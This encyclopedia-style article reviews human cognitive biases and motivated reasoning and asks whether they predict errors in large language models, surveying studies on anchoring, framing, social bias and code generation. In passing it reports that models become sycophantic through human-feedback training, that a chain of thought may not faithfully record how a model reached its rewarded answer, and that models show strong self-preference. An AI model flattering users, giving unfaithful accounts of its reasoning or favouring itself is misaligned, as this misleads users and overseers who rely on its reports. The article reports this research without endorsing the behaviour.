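# Human Cognitive Biases and Motivated Reasoning as Models of AI Error

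## Heuristics, biases, motivated reasoning and the standard of rational choice

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated normative standard, meaning a rule that defines the correct answer, such as logic, Bayes' rule or expected utility. The errors must lean in one direction, so someone who guesses too high as often as too low is inaccurate but not biased. Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the desire to reach a particular conclusion affects how someone searches for and weighs evidence. Psychologists developed both ideas to describe people, and in the 2020s researchers began to apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from enormous quantities of human writing and make some mistakes that resemble human ones.

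It is an open question whether the resemblance helps predict what such a system will get wrong. Economists and decision theorists start instead from an idealised agent who has consistent preferences and always picks the option that best satisfies them. Psychologists developed the study of error in argument with that ideal, and most of their famous experiments show that people depart from it.

### Heuristics and biases

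The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the study of heuristics and biases around 1970. In their 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*, they argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities using a few heuristics, quick rules of judgement that use only part of the available information. These rules usually work well. For example, distant objects look less sharp than near ones, so blur is a fair guide to distance, but on a hazy day it makes everything seem further away than it is. Tversky and Kahneman thought that judgements of probability go wrong in the same way. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), and how likely a person is to belong to a group by how closely that person resembles its typical member (the representativeness heuristic). They make errors when ease of recall or resemblance does not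 match actual frequency.

Anchoring is the simplest of the effects to produce. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65, and payoffs for accuracy did not reduce the gap. An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. High school students with five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while others who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The wheel experiment shows a bias whatever the true percentage of African countries is, because an irrelevant number should not affect the estimate. It also gives a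 human direction, which is the direction in which a manipulation shifts people's answers, in this case towards the anchor.

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated base-rate neglect by showing people short personality sketches, said to come from a group of either 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The subjects gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. That evidence is the same in both conditions and cancels out, so the odds in the 70-engineer condition should be (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.3/0.7), or about 5.44 times, the odds in the other. But subjects in the two conditions gave nearly the same answers. They neglected the base rate even when the sketch was written to contain no useful information. Given such a sketch of a man named Dick,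 subjects in both conditions answered 50%, although people who saw no sketch correctly answered 70% or 30%.

Medical tests give the standard worked example. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, that a test detects 90% of cases, and that it also comes back positive for 9% of healthy people. Someone tests positive. Bayes' rule gives

P(disease | positive) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.0090 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092,

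or about 9%. In a town of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. A person who answers "90%" has taken the chance of a positive result given the disease for the chance of the disease given a positive result, and has left the 1% out of the reckoning.

The conjunction fallacy breaks an even simpler rule, that two things cannot be more probable together than either is alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second,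 which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out the possibility that the students had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", which would make their answer sensible. When they replaced the plain option with "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the conjunction higher. When people could win $10 by betting on one of the two statements, 56% bet on the conjunction. Another problem did not use the word "probability". Subjects could win $25 if a sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red, and 65% of those who played for real money chose green-red-green-red-red-red over a shorter sequence contained within it. Training in statistics helped somewhat. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses,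 36% committed the fallacy on a rating-scale version of the Linda problem. Expertise in the subject matter helped much less, since practising physicians broke the rule in 91% of their direct comparisons of symptoms. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has objected that many such answers are not errors, but the die problem, at least, is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of a word.

The remaining two effects concern choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one; 72% chose the certain option. Another group saw the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that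 nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would; 78% chose the gamble. Framing effects of this kind shift choices predictably, towards caution when the options are described as gains and towards risk when they are described as losses.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their model of how people choose among risks. In it, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than as final states. Each further life or dollar counts for less than the last, which favours the sure thing among gains and the gamble among losses. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, an effect called loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured it in 25 graduate students in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they also had an even chance of winning at least $202. The median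 loss-aversion coefficient, the factor by which losses outweigh equal gains in the fitted model, was 2.25. The sample was very small, but Brown, Imai and colleagues later pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean between 1.8 and 2.1.

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reran the original experiments on risky choice with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the items, though the effects were somewhat weaker. But the size of a bias, and even its direction, can vary with the task. In the engineer and lawyer problem, people rely too heavily on the evidence they are given. When the same researchers asked about coloured balls drawn from an urn, people drew far weaker conclusions than the evidence justified. Predicting an error from the human record therefore requires knowing which of the tasks studied in people the new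 task resembles, and in what respect.

### Fast intuition and slow deliberation

Most of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract but failed to apply it to the Linda problem. Kahneman later explained such lapses with a dual-process account, which his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made widely known. Fast, automatic processes, which he called System 1, produce an impression without effort. Slower, more effortful processes, which he called System 2, can check the impression and override it, but often do not. In the usual example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind as the price of the ball, but a quick check shows that it is five.

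Psychologists dispute the two-system account. Few deny that people can answer quickly or think a matter over, but critics doubt that speed, lack of effort, unawareness and error reliably occur together, or that slowness, control and logic do. A chess master's instant judgement of a position, for example, is usually right. Some researchers would replace the two systems with a single process that varies by degree.

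The evidence on whether deliberation removes bias is mixed. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews experiments in which people had a reason to judge accurately, such as expecting to justify their judgements to others. In several of these, subjects relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and anchored less when they judged probabilities. Time pressure made the same biases worse. Both results fit the idea that a slow process checks fast impressions. But hindsight bias and availability errors persisted even when people had reason to be accurate, and in one study people who had to justify themselves were more easily swayed by irrelevant details about a person, apparently because they thought harder about them. Kunda's explanation is that extra thought helps only people who have a better rule, recognise it as better and can recall it. The Linda experiments support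 this explanation, since 65% of 58 students who were given both the correct argument and a bad argument from resemblance found the bad one more convincing.

### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

None of the biases described so far depends on what people want. Tversky and Kahneman said explicitly that wishful thinking did not cause them, and noted that several persisted even when subjects earned rewards for correct answers. Motivated reasoning is a different source of error. For a time, many psychologists doubted that it existed, because ordinary beliefs could explain what looked like wishful thinking. A 1965 study, for example, found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking's dangers. Smokers may not have wanted the report to be true, or they may have already believed that smoking was fairly safe and doubted the report because it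 contradicted that belief.

Kunda, a social psychologist then at Princeton, tried to separate the two explanations. She gave people an article saying that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than women who drank little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Men presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article, and they showed no such difference. Other experiments assigned the motive at random, which rules out a difference in prior beliefs as the explanation. In one, subjects watched a man answer a set of history questions perfectly before a trivia game. Those who expected him as a partner rated his knowledge more highly than those who expected him as an opponent.

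Kunda defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the true conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular conclusion. Experimenters can induce either. According to *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), experimenters usually induce an accuracy goal by asking subjects to be even-handed or warning them that they will have to justify their opinions, and a directional goal by drawing attention to a political party's position or the subject's own values.

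In the most influential part of her work, Kunda argued that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draw that conclusion only if they succeed. Bias enters as they search for support. They retrieve memories, beliefs and rules of inference that favour the conclusion, and fail to notice that a different goal would have brought different ones to mind. In one experiment, students led to regard introversion as desirable recalled their own introverted behaviour faster, and their extraverted behaviour more slowly, than students led to admire extraversion.

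People can retrieve statistical rules selectively in the same way. In a well-known problem, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was a green cab, and people typically ignore how few of the city's cabs are green. Subjects who answered as though they were the green company's lawyer used this base rate when it was low, and gave much lower estimates of the probability that the cab was green. Their directional goal led them towards the correct rule. As Kunda acknowledged, the experiment does not show whether they looked only for a rule that suited their client or just thought harder.

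Motivated reasoning is also limited because people need to justify their conclusions. Subjects who hoped that their opponent was ignorant of history still rated him above average, because they had seen him get everything right. Heavy caffeine drinkers conceded that some parts of an unwelcome study were strong, but found them less strong than other readers did. Motivated reasoning therefore shifts people's judgements within the range the evidence allows and seldom makes them deny the evidence outright, so it is hard to detect in any single judgement. To detect it, researchers need to compare people with opposite goals who are given the same evidence, or people with the same goal who are given opposite evidence.

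Careful thought therefore does not reliably protect against motivated reasoning. Kunda suggested that wanting to be accurate may even strengthen the bias when a person also wants a particular answer, because a more thorough search turns up more support for it. As of 1990, nobody had tested this properly. In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Kahan argues that, in dual-process terms, goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions. He adds that researchers have found this pattern even in expert scientists weighing evidence. Kunda acknowledged that her evidence for a biased search of memory was mostly indirect. She also left aside how the mind represents a motive, though in some of the experiments she reviewed, the effect depended on bodily arousal and disappeared when subjects took a tranquilliser.

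### Expected utility

Bayes' rule and the conjunction rule are standards for belief. The corresponding standard for choice is expected utility. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and a rational agent on this view picks the option with the highest sum. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s. They started from preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Write L ≽ M for "the agent likes L at least as much as M", and L ~ M for indifference. Write pL + (1 − p)N for a compound gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. The axioms are these:

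- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p, from 0 to 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two options does not change their order. For every N and every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

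According to the representation theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for L as for M. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale.

The proof is fairly simple when the number of outcomes is finite. If B is the best outcome and W the worst, continuity implies that for each outcome x there is a probability u(x) at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that gives B with probability u(x) and W otherwise. By independence, the agent is also indifferent between a lottery and the same lottery with every outcome replaced by its matching gamble. Each lottery therefore reduces to a single chance of getting B instead of W. This chance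 is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, which is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery for which it is larger.

Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent. The theorem shows that an observer can describe a coherent agent's choices as if they maximised some quantity. It does not specify what the agent wants or show that the agent calculates anything. The observer derives the quantity from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what the agent chooses, not from what it says. Why anyone should obey the axioms is a separate question. Defenders often answer that an agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left it where it began (a "money pump"). Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* describes the theory as a model of an idealised decision maker, not of how real people behave.

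Real people violate independence fairly reliably. In their 1992 article Tversky and Kahneman put two choices to 156 money managers, with payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index:

| | Change below 30 | Change of 30 to 35 | Change above 35 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option f | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| First choice, option g | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
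| Second choice, option f′ | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Second choice, option g′ | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

Within each choice, the two options pay the same amount if the change is below 30, so that column should not affect the decision. Without it the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers f to g should also prefer f′ to g′. Yet 53% of the managers chose f and then g′, a combination that no single utility function fits. The certainty of $25,000 attracted them in the first choice, and when neither option offered that certainty, they chose the larger prize.

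The disease problem shows a more basic failure. The axioms apply to lotteries however they are described, so a person whose choice flips between "200 saved" and "400 die" has no stable preference for the axioms to constrain. Loss aversion is a less clear case. Someone who dislikes losses twice as much as he likes gains can satisfy all four axioms if he always measures both from the same starting point. His preferences become inconsistent when the starting point changes with the description, so that the same outcome counts as a gain under one description and a loss under another.

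### How a language model is made

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In the first and longest stage of training, developers run the network over a large collection of books, web pages and computer code, adjusting the parameters after each batch to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training reduces the sum of −log P(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

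A model at this stage mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers turn the model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it further on examples of requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning usually follows. In the version that relies on human feedback, people choose the response they prefer from each pair, and developers train a second network to predict those preferences. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher on the second network. People tend to like responses that agree with them, and several researchers have traced sycophancy to this stage. A sycophantic model agrees with the user's stated view even when that view is wrong.

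Developers can also reward a model for results that a computer can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. This method became central in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing, in a text called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for later tokens, so an early step can affect everything after it, and the model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. This process resembles slow deliberation in people. However, the reward typically depends on the final answer, so a chain of thought can lead to a rewarded answer without accurately recording how the model arrived at it.

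Bias could enter at any of these stages. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CogBias* that human biases pervade the text on which models train, and that a model may learn them along with the language. They also cite evidence that instruction tuning strengthens certain biases. They define a cognitive bias in a language model much as psychologists do, as a systematic and reproducible deviation from the correct answer on tasks where the correct answer can be computed. They measure it much as Tversky and Kahneman did, by presenting each problem with and without a trigger, such as an irrelevant high number, and taking the difference between the responses. Such a test can show that a model anchors, but not that it does so for the same reason people do.

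## The view that human biases predict machine errors

A language model's mistakes are hard to predict because the range of possible questions is vast and nobody can infer the likely mistakes from the model's parameters. Some psychologists and computer scientists propose starting with questions that people reliably get wrong, which psychologists have been collecting for fifty years.

This view has a weak and a strong form. The weak form holds that known human biases are a source of tests for models, because a question that exposes a bias in people is more likely than an arbitrary question to expose an error in a model, whatever the reason. Huang and colleagues take this position when they say that "cognitive bias", in their benchmark, means behaviour that functionally resembles a human bias and implies nothing about the process behind it. The strong form holds that people and models make the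 same errors because the same mechanism produces them. The social psychologist Mahzarin Banaji comes close to this in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, where she speaks of developers building AI with "separate systems of thought very much like ours", one implicit and one reportable.

The strong claim predicts more than the weak one. If a model anchors for the same reason people do, then whatever reduces anchoring in people should also reduce it in the model, and the two should make similar errors on problems that nobody has yet tried on either. The weak claim supports neither prediction, and it could be true even if every resemblance had a different cause in models than in people.

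### Three arguments for transfer

The most familiar argument starts from the text on which models train:

1. People's biases leave regular traces in what they write.
2. Training adjusts a model to reproduce the regularities in its text, whether or not they are accurate.
3. Later training does not remove all of these traces.
4. A model will therefore tend to err in the same direction as the people who wrote the text.

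Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) defend the second premise in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. They argue that a model tends to repeat the most common patterns of usage because its main objective is to predict words. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) adds experimental support, finding that models trained further on tweets by American partisans took on the biases of those tweets.

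For stereotypes, the argument from text even supports the strong claim. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a view that has become more widely held in psychology over the past decade. On this view, people acquire implicit biases by automatically tracking which things occur together, whatever they consciously believe. Simple programs that represent each word by the words near it learn similar associations from ordinary text. A person and a language model could therefore come to associate men with careers in much the same way.

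The first premise is harder to defend for other biases. Many sentences link men with careers, but few writers see a random number before they write down an estimate, as subjects do in anchoring experiments. Steven Lehr, who often works with Banaji, makes a similar point about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions contradict their beliefs. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), he says that cognitive dissonance, unlike biases about groups, is not known to be embedded in language. Such biases might reach a model by other routes. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) suggests that psychology papers describing a bias can lead a model to show that bias in its answers. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* lists human annotations of training data as another route.

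A second argument concerns the limits on any reasoner:

1. No reasoner with limited time and memory can weigh everything relevant to a hard problem.
2. It must therefore use shortcuts that leave some information out.
3. A shortcut produces systematic errors wherever the missing information matters.
4. People and language models face similar problems under similar limits, so they arrive at similar shortcuts.

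The first three premises are hard to dispute, but they apply equally to a chess program or an insect. They imply that a model will have some biases, but only the fourth implies that these will be human biases. The fourth is also the most doubtful, because models and people have different limits. A language model can take in a whole book at once, which no person can, but it performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes.

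The closest evidence for the fourth premise comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. They had models allocate tasks among invented groups that did not differ in ability. The models still came to sort the groups into different tasks, more sharply than human participants did. People do this because they explore too little and judge a whole group by a few early results. Rewarding the models for exploring reduced the sorting, which suggests a similar cause. Because the groups were invented, the models could not have learned stereotypes about them from text. However, the models gathered too little evidence, which is not quite the same as having too little computation to process it.

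The third argument requires no assumption about causes. To test a system from the outside, an experimenter needs a guess about what it will get wrong and an experiment that would reveal the error. The psychological literature offers both, because psychologists also had to study their subjects from the outside. An experimenter can give a model both versions of a classic problem, knowing in advance which error to look for. This supports only the weak claim, which is enough for some researchers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a psychological test of implicit bias for models. They say they wanted to borrow psychological methods, not to anthropomorphise the models.

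### Framing, anchoring and availability in a code-writing model

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, were the first to use the method systematically. They tested two models that wrote computer programs, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. Programs suit the purpose because a computer can check whether they work. Most of the prompts came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, each with a written description of what the program should do.

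Jones and Steinhardt used a human bias to choose a change to the prompt that might cause errors but left the task essentially unchanged. They measured whether accuracy fell, then checked whether the model's programs contained the particular mistake the bias had led them to expect.

They treated framing as reliance on irrelevant information. Before each problem, they inserted an unrelated function (a self-contained piece of a program) ending in a line that, for example, printed "Hello world!" or stopped the program with an error. Codex solved 32.9% of the original problems but only 2.4% to 10.6% of the altered ones, depending on the line. The irrelevant line appeared in 81% of its answers to the altered problems, compared with 4.5% of its answers to the originals. CodeGen behaved similarly.

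To test for anchoring, they added a function to the prompt that began like a correct solution and then went wrong, for example by looping through the inputs and printing each one. Accuracy fell again. When the prompt also contained at least one line of the correct solution, Codex reused the misplaced loop in 32% to 61% of its programs. Many of the programs mixed lines from the faulty function with other steps instead of copying it verbatim, and a few of those worked. This mixing resembles how people start from a given number and adjust too little.

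For the availability test, Jones and Steinhardt guessed that programmers more often square numbers and then add them than add numbers and then square the total. If so, Codex should tend to use the more common order even when asked for the rarer one. Across 12 combinations of operations, its accuracy fell from 50% to 17% when the prompt reversed the usual order. In 75% of the cases where the reversal caused an error, Codex wrote the program for the usual order. The sample was very small, however, and Jones and Steinhardt did not count how often each order appears in the training data.

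They also tested attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. When they asked for a function that added its inputs but gave it a misleading name such as "product_plus_2", Codex followed the description less than 5% of the time and the name 52% to 80% of the time, depending on where the name appeared. They used the same idea to look for a more dangerous error. They asked for programs that would delete only the files that used every software package on a list, and predicted that Codex would check an easier condition, such as whether a file used any of them. With one or two packages on the list, Codex got 90% of the programs right. With three or more, at least 80% of its programs deleted files they should have kept. This fits the argument from limited computation, which implies that such errors should appear as problems get harder.

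In a smaller experiment, Jones and Steinhardt asked GPT-3, OpenAI's general text model of the time, questions such as how long the Mississippi is. An anchor 50% above or below the true figure moved the estimate towards the anchor in 43% of cases and away from it in 11%, though about a third of the answers were gibberish. On problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, GPT-3, like people, chose the gamble far more often when the options mentioned deaths rather than lives saved. When the gamble had a higher chance of success, GPT-3 chose it under both descriptions.

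All three models are long obsolete, and some of the analogies are loose. Tversky and Kahneman's frames redescribe the same outcomes, whereas an irrelevant function adds new text to the prompt. Jones and Steinhardt acknowledge that some of the errors may reflect what is likely in real code. A system built to continue text might repeat a line because programs often contain repeated lines. They describe people as a "reference system", a source of ideas about a different system, so their results support the weak claim without depending on the strong one.

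### Amplification and growth

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a commentary from July 2026, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue that models exaggerate human biases, develop some that their data do not contain, and often become more biased with each generation. This is their answer to developers who sometimes respond to findings of bias by saying that a model merely mirrors its data, which would make cleaner data the remedy. Marin-Llobet and colleagues partly blame alignment training, the further training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. In their view, it teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but leaves the underlying association in place, where it can still affect decisions.

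Their evidence that models exaggerate human biases includes *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on realistic moral dilemmas. People often show omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good, and the models showed it more strongly. Unlike the human participants, most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

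Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr et al., 2025), in which GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluated him. Its evaluations shifted toward the essay's position more than people's typically do, and shifted even more when the prompt appeared to let it choose which essay to write. Psychologists usually attribute such shifts in people to cognitive dissonance.

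In both results, the effects are larger than in humans, but neither result shows that a model inherited them from humans. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that training and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Omission bias therefore seems to have come from chatbot training rather than from the original training text.

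In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the experiment with essays that the user supplied. The model's evaluations still shifted, although it had written nothing that could conflict with its attitudes. The experiment did not vary the appearance of choice, so it does not explain the extra effect of choice.

Most of the evidence of growth across generations concerns social groups. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama models of different sizes before alignment training. As size and training data increased, the models agreed less often with openly stated stereotypes but gave more stereotyped answers when asked to match names or groups with words. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.03 on the first measure and about 0.72 on the second, where 1 means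 that every response was stereotyped.

In 2024, Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and also found stronger associations in larger models, but the bias in the models' decisions seemed unrelated to size. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji found in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually judged character from faces with even more bias than GPT-4o. Newer and larger models also sorted the invented groups more sharply in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

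These studies do not show whether anchoring or framing effects grow, and other measures of social bias have moved the opposite way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of job applications that were identical except for names typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment on large American employers. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap.

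*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 22 gender biases across six models, all in favour of women, and suggests that safety training may have overcorrected. Training can also strengthen a bias against a disadvantaged group. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) traces increased age bias in the Olmo models' hiring decisions to supervised fine-tuning, which follows the initial training on text.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues could reply that models still show the old stereotypes on subtler tests. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 match one Black and one White candidate to two jobs, it tended to recommend the White candidate as an executive and the Black candidate as a secretary. But reasoning before answering can weaken even hidden associations. Apsel and Jones used Bai and colleagues' word-matching test, on which 0 means no bias and 1 the maximum. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average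 score fell from 0.589 to 0.181, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Social bias therefore grows on some indirect measures, but not in newer models generally.

### What the view predicts for particular biases

The predictions become more specific if one asks what causes each bias in people and whether the same cause is present in a language model. Psychologists dispute several of these causes, so the table gives only the usual explanations.

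| Human bias | Usual explanation in people | Does a language model share the cause? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Habits of language: people absorb which groups and traits occur together | Yes, it learns similar pairings from text | Errors in the human direction on indirect tests, unless later training counteracts them |
| Availability | Memory: some examples come to mind more easily than others | Partly; it has no personal past, but common patterns in its training text become more probable | Errors towards whatever is common in text, even where vivid personal experience would mislead people differently |
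| Anchoring | Limited effort: people stop adjusting too soon | Partly; its computation is limited too, but it can reason at length without tiring | A shift towards the anchor, smaller when the model reasons first |
| Framing | Emotion: losses hurt more than equal gains please | No known equivalent, though its text records how people react to losses | The human reversal on familiar problems, less reliably on new ones |
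| Omission bias | Social motives: people expect more blame for harm they cause than for harm they allow | Not directly, though the people who rate its answers may prefer caution | A preference for inaction that appears or grows with chatbot training |
| Cognitive dissonance | Emotion: acting against one's beliefs is uncomfortable | No known equivalent | On the strong claim, a shift that depends on the model's own choice; on the weak claim, only a reason to run the test |

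The prediction in the omission row fits Cheung and colleagues' results, although such a prediction is easier to write after seeing them. For dissonance, *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* describes the human cause as a state of psychological stress. A shift that occurs when someone else wrote the essay does not require such a state.

Using the causes of human biases to predict a model's biases can also mislead. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found very strong self-preference in four widely used models over about 20,000 queries. People's self-preference seems to depend on having a self to be fond of, so a researcher who tested only for biases whose human causes a model plausibly shares would have missed it in these models.

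### Whether a long catalogue can fit any error

Psychologists have named well over a hundred biases, and some, such as those in the engineer and urn problems, predict opposite errors, so someone can find a human precedent whichever way a model errs in weighing evidence. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found evidence of each bias in at least some models.

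Malberg and colleagues' finding that every bias appeared in at least one model is weak evidence that the catalogue of human biases predicts what a particular model will do. If a bias did not exist and each of 20 models had an independent 5% chance of appearing to show it by accident, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This calculation does not show that the findings were accidents.

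The best answer to this objection is to name the wrong output before running the test, as Jones and Steinhardt did. Anchoring predicts a shift towards the anchor, so a shift away from it counts against the prediction. In their test with misleading names, 16% to 44% of Codex's programs were wrong in ways they had not predicted, and they reported these separately. Predictions made this way can fail. According to *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, people's confidence falls as a task gets harder, but GPT-4's stayed high. The objection still holds against anyone who sees an odd answer first and then looks for a bias to match it.

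A long catalogue of human biases can also miss errors that people do not make. Cheung and colleagues compared logically equivalent wordings and found that the models leaned towards "no", a bias that no one would have expected from what is known about people. Jones and Steinhardt accept that machines may err in ways that no familiar system does, and they call for methods that study a model's errors without comparing it to another system. They did not compare the success rate of their tests with that of tests drawn from another source, such as the statistics of the training text. Their experiments therefore show that human biases can help researchers find real errors in models, but not that these biases are the best guide available.

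## The view that machine errors follow from what models are trained to do

Researchers can also base tests for a language model on the task and text developers used to train it, without drawing on human psychology. Training makes a model good at one task, and users then ask it to do others. Errors should appear where these tasks conflict, and someone who understands the training task can roughly predict where. Psychologists had already explained human errors in this way, partly in opposition to Tversky and Kahneman.

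### Ecological rationality

Gigerenzer calls a heuristic ecologically rational if it fits the structure of the environment in which people use it, and he argues that nobody can judge a heuristic without looking at that environment. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe asking American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. The Germans knew much less about either city, but all of them chose correctly, because many had never heard of San Antonio and picked the name they recognised. This rule works because people hear more about large cities than small ones, but it would be useless for guessing which city is further above sea level.

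Ignoring information can make judgements more accurate. A heuristic called take-the-best compares two options using only the most reliable clue that separates them. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, tested it against multiple regression, which weighs every clue, on 20 real data sets. Regression was slightly better on the data used to fit it (77% correct against 75%), but take-the-best was better on new data (71% against 68%) because regression had fitted accidents of the sample as well as real patterns.

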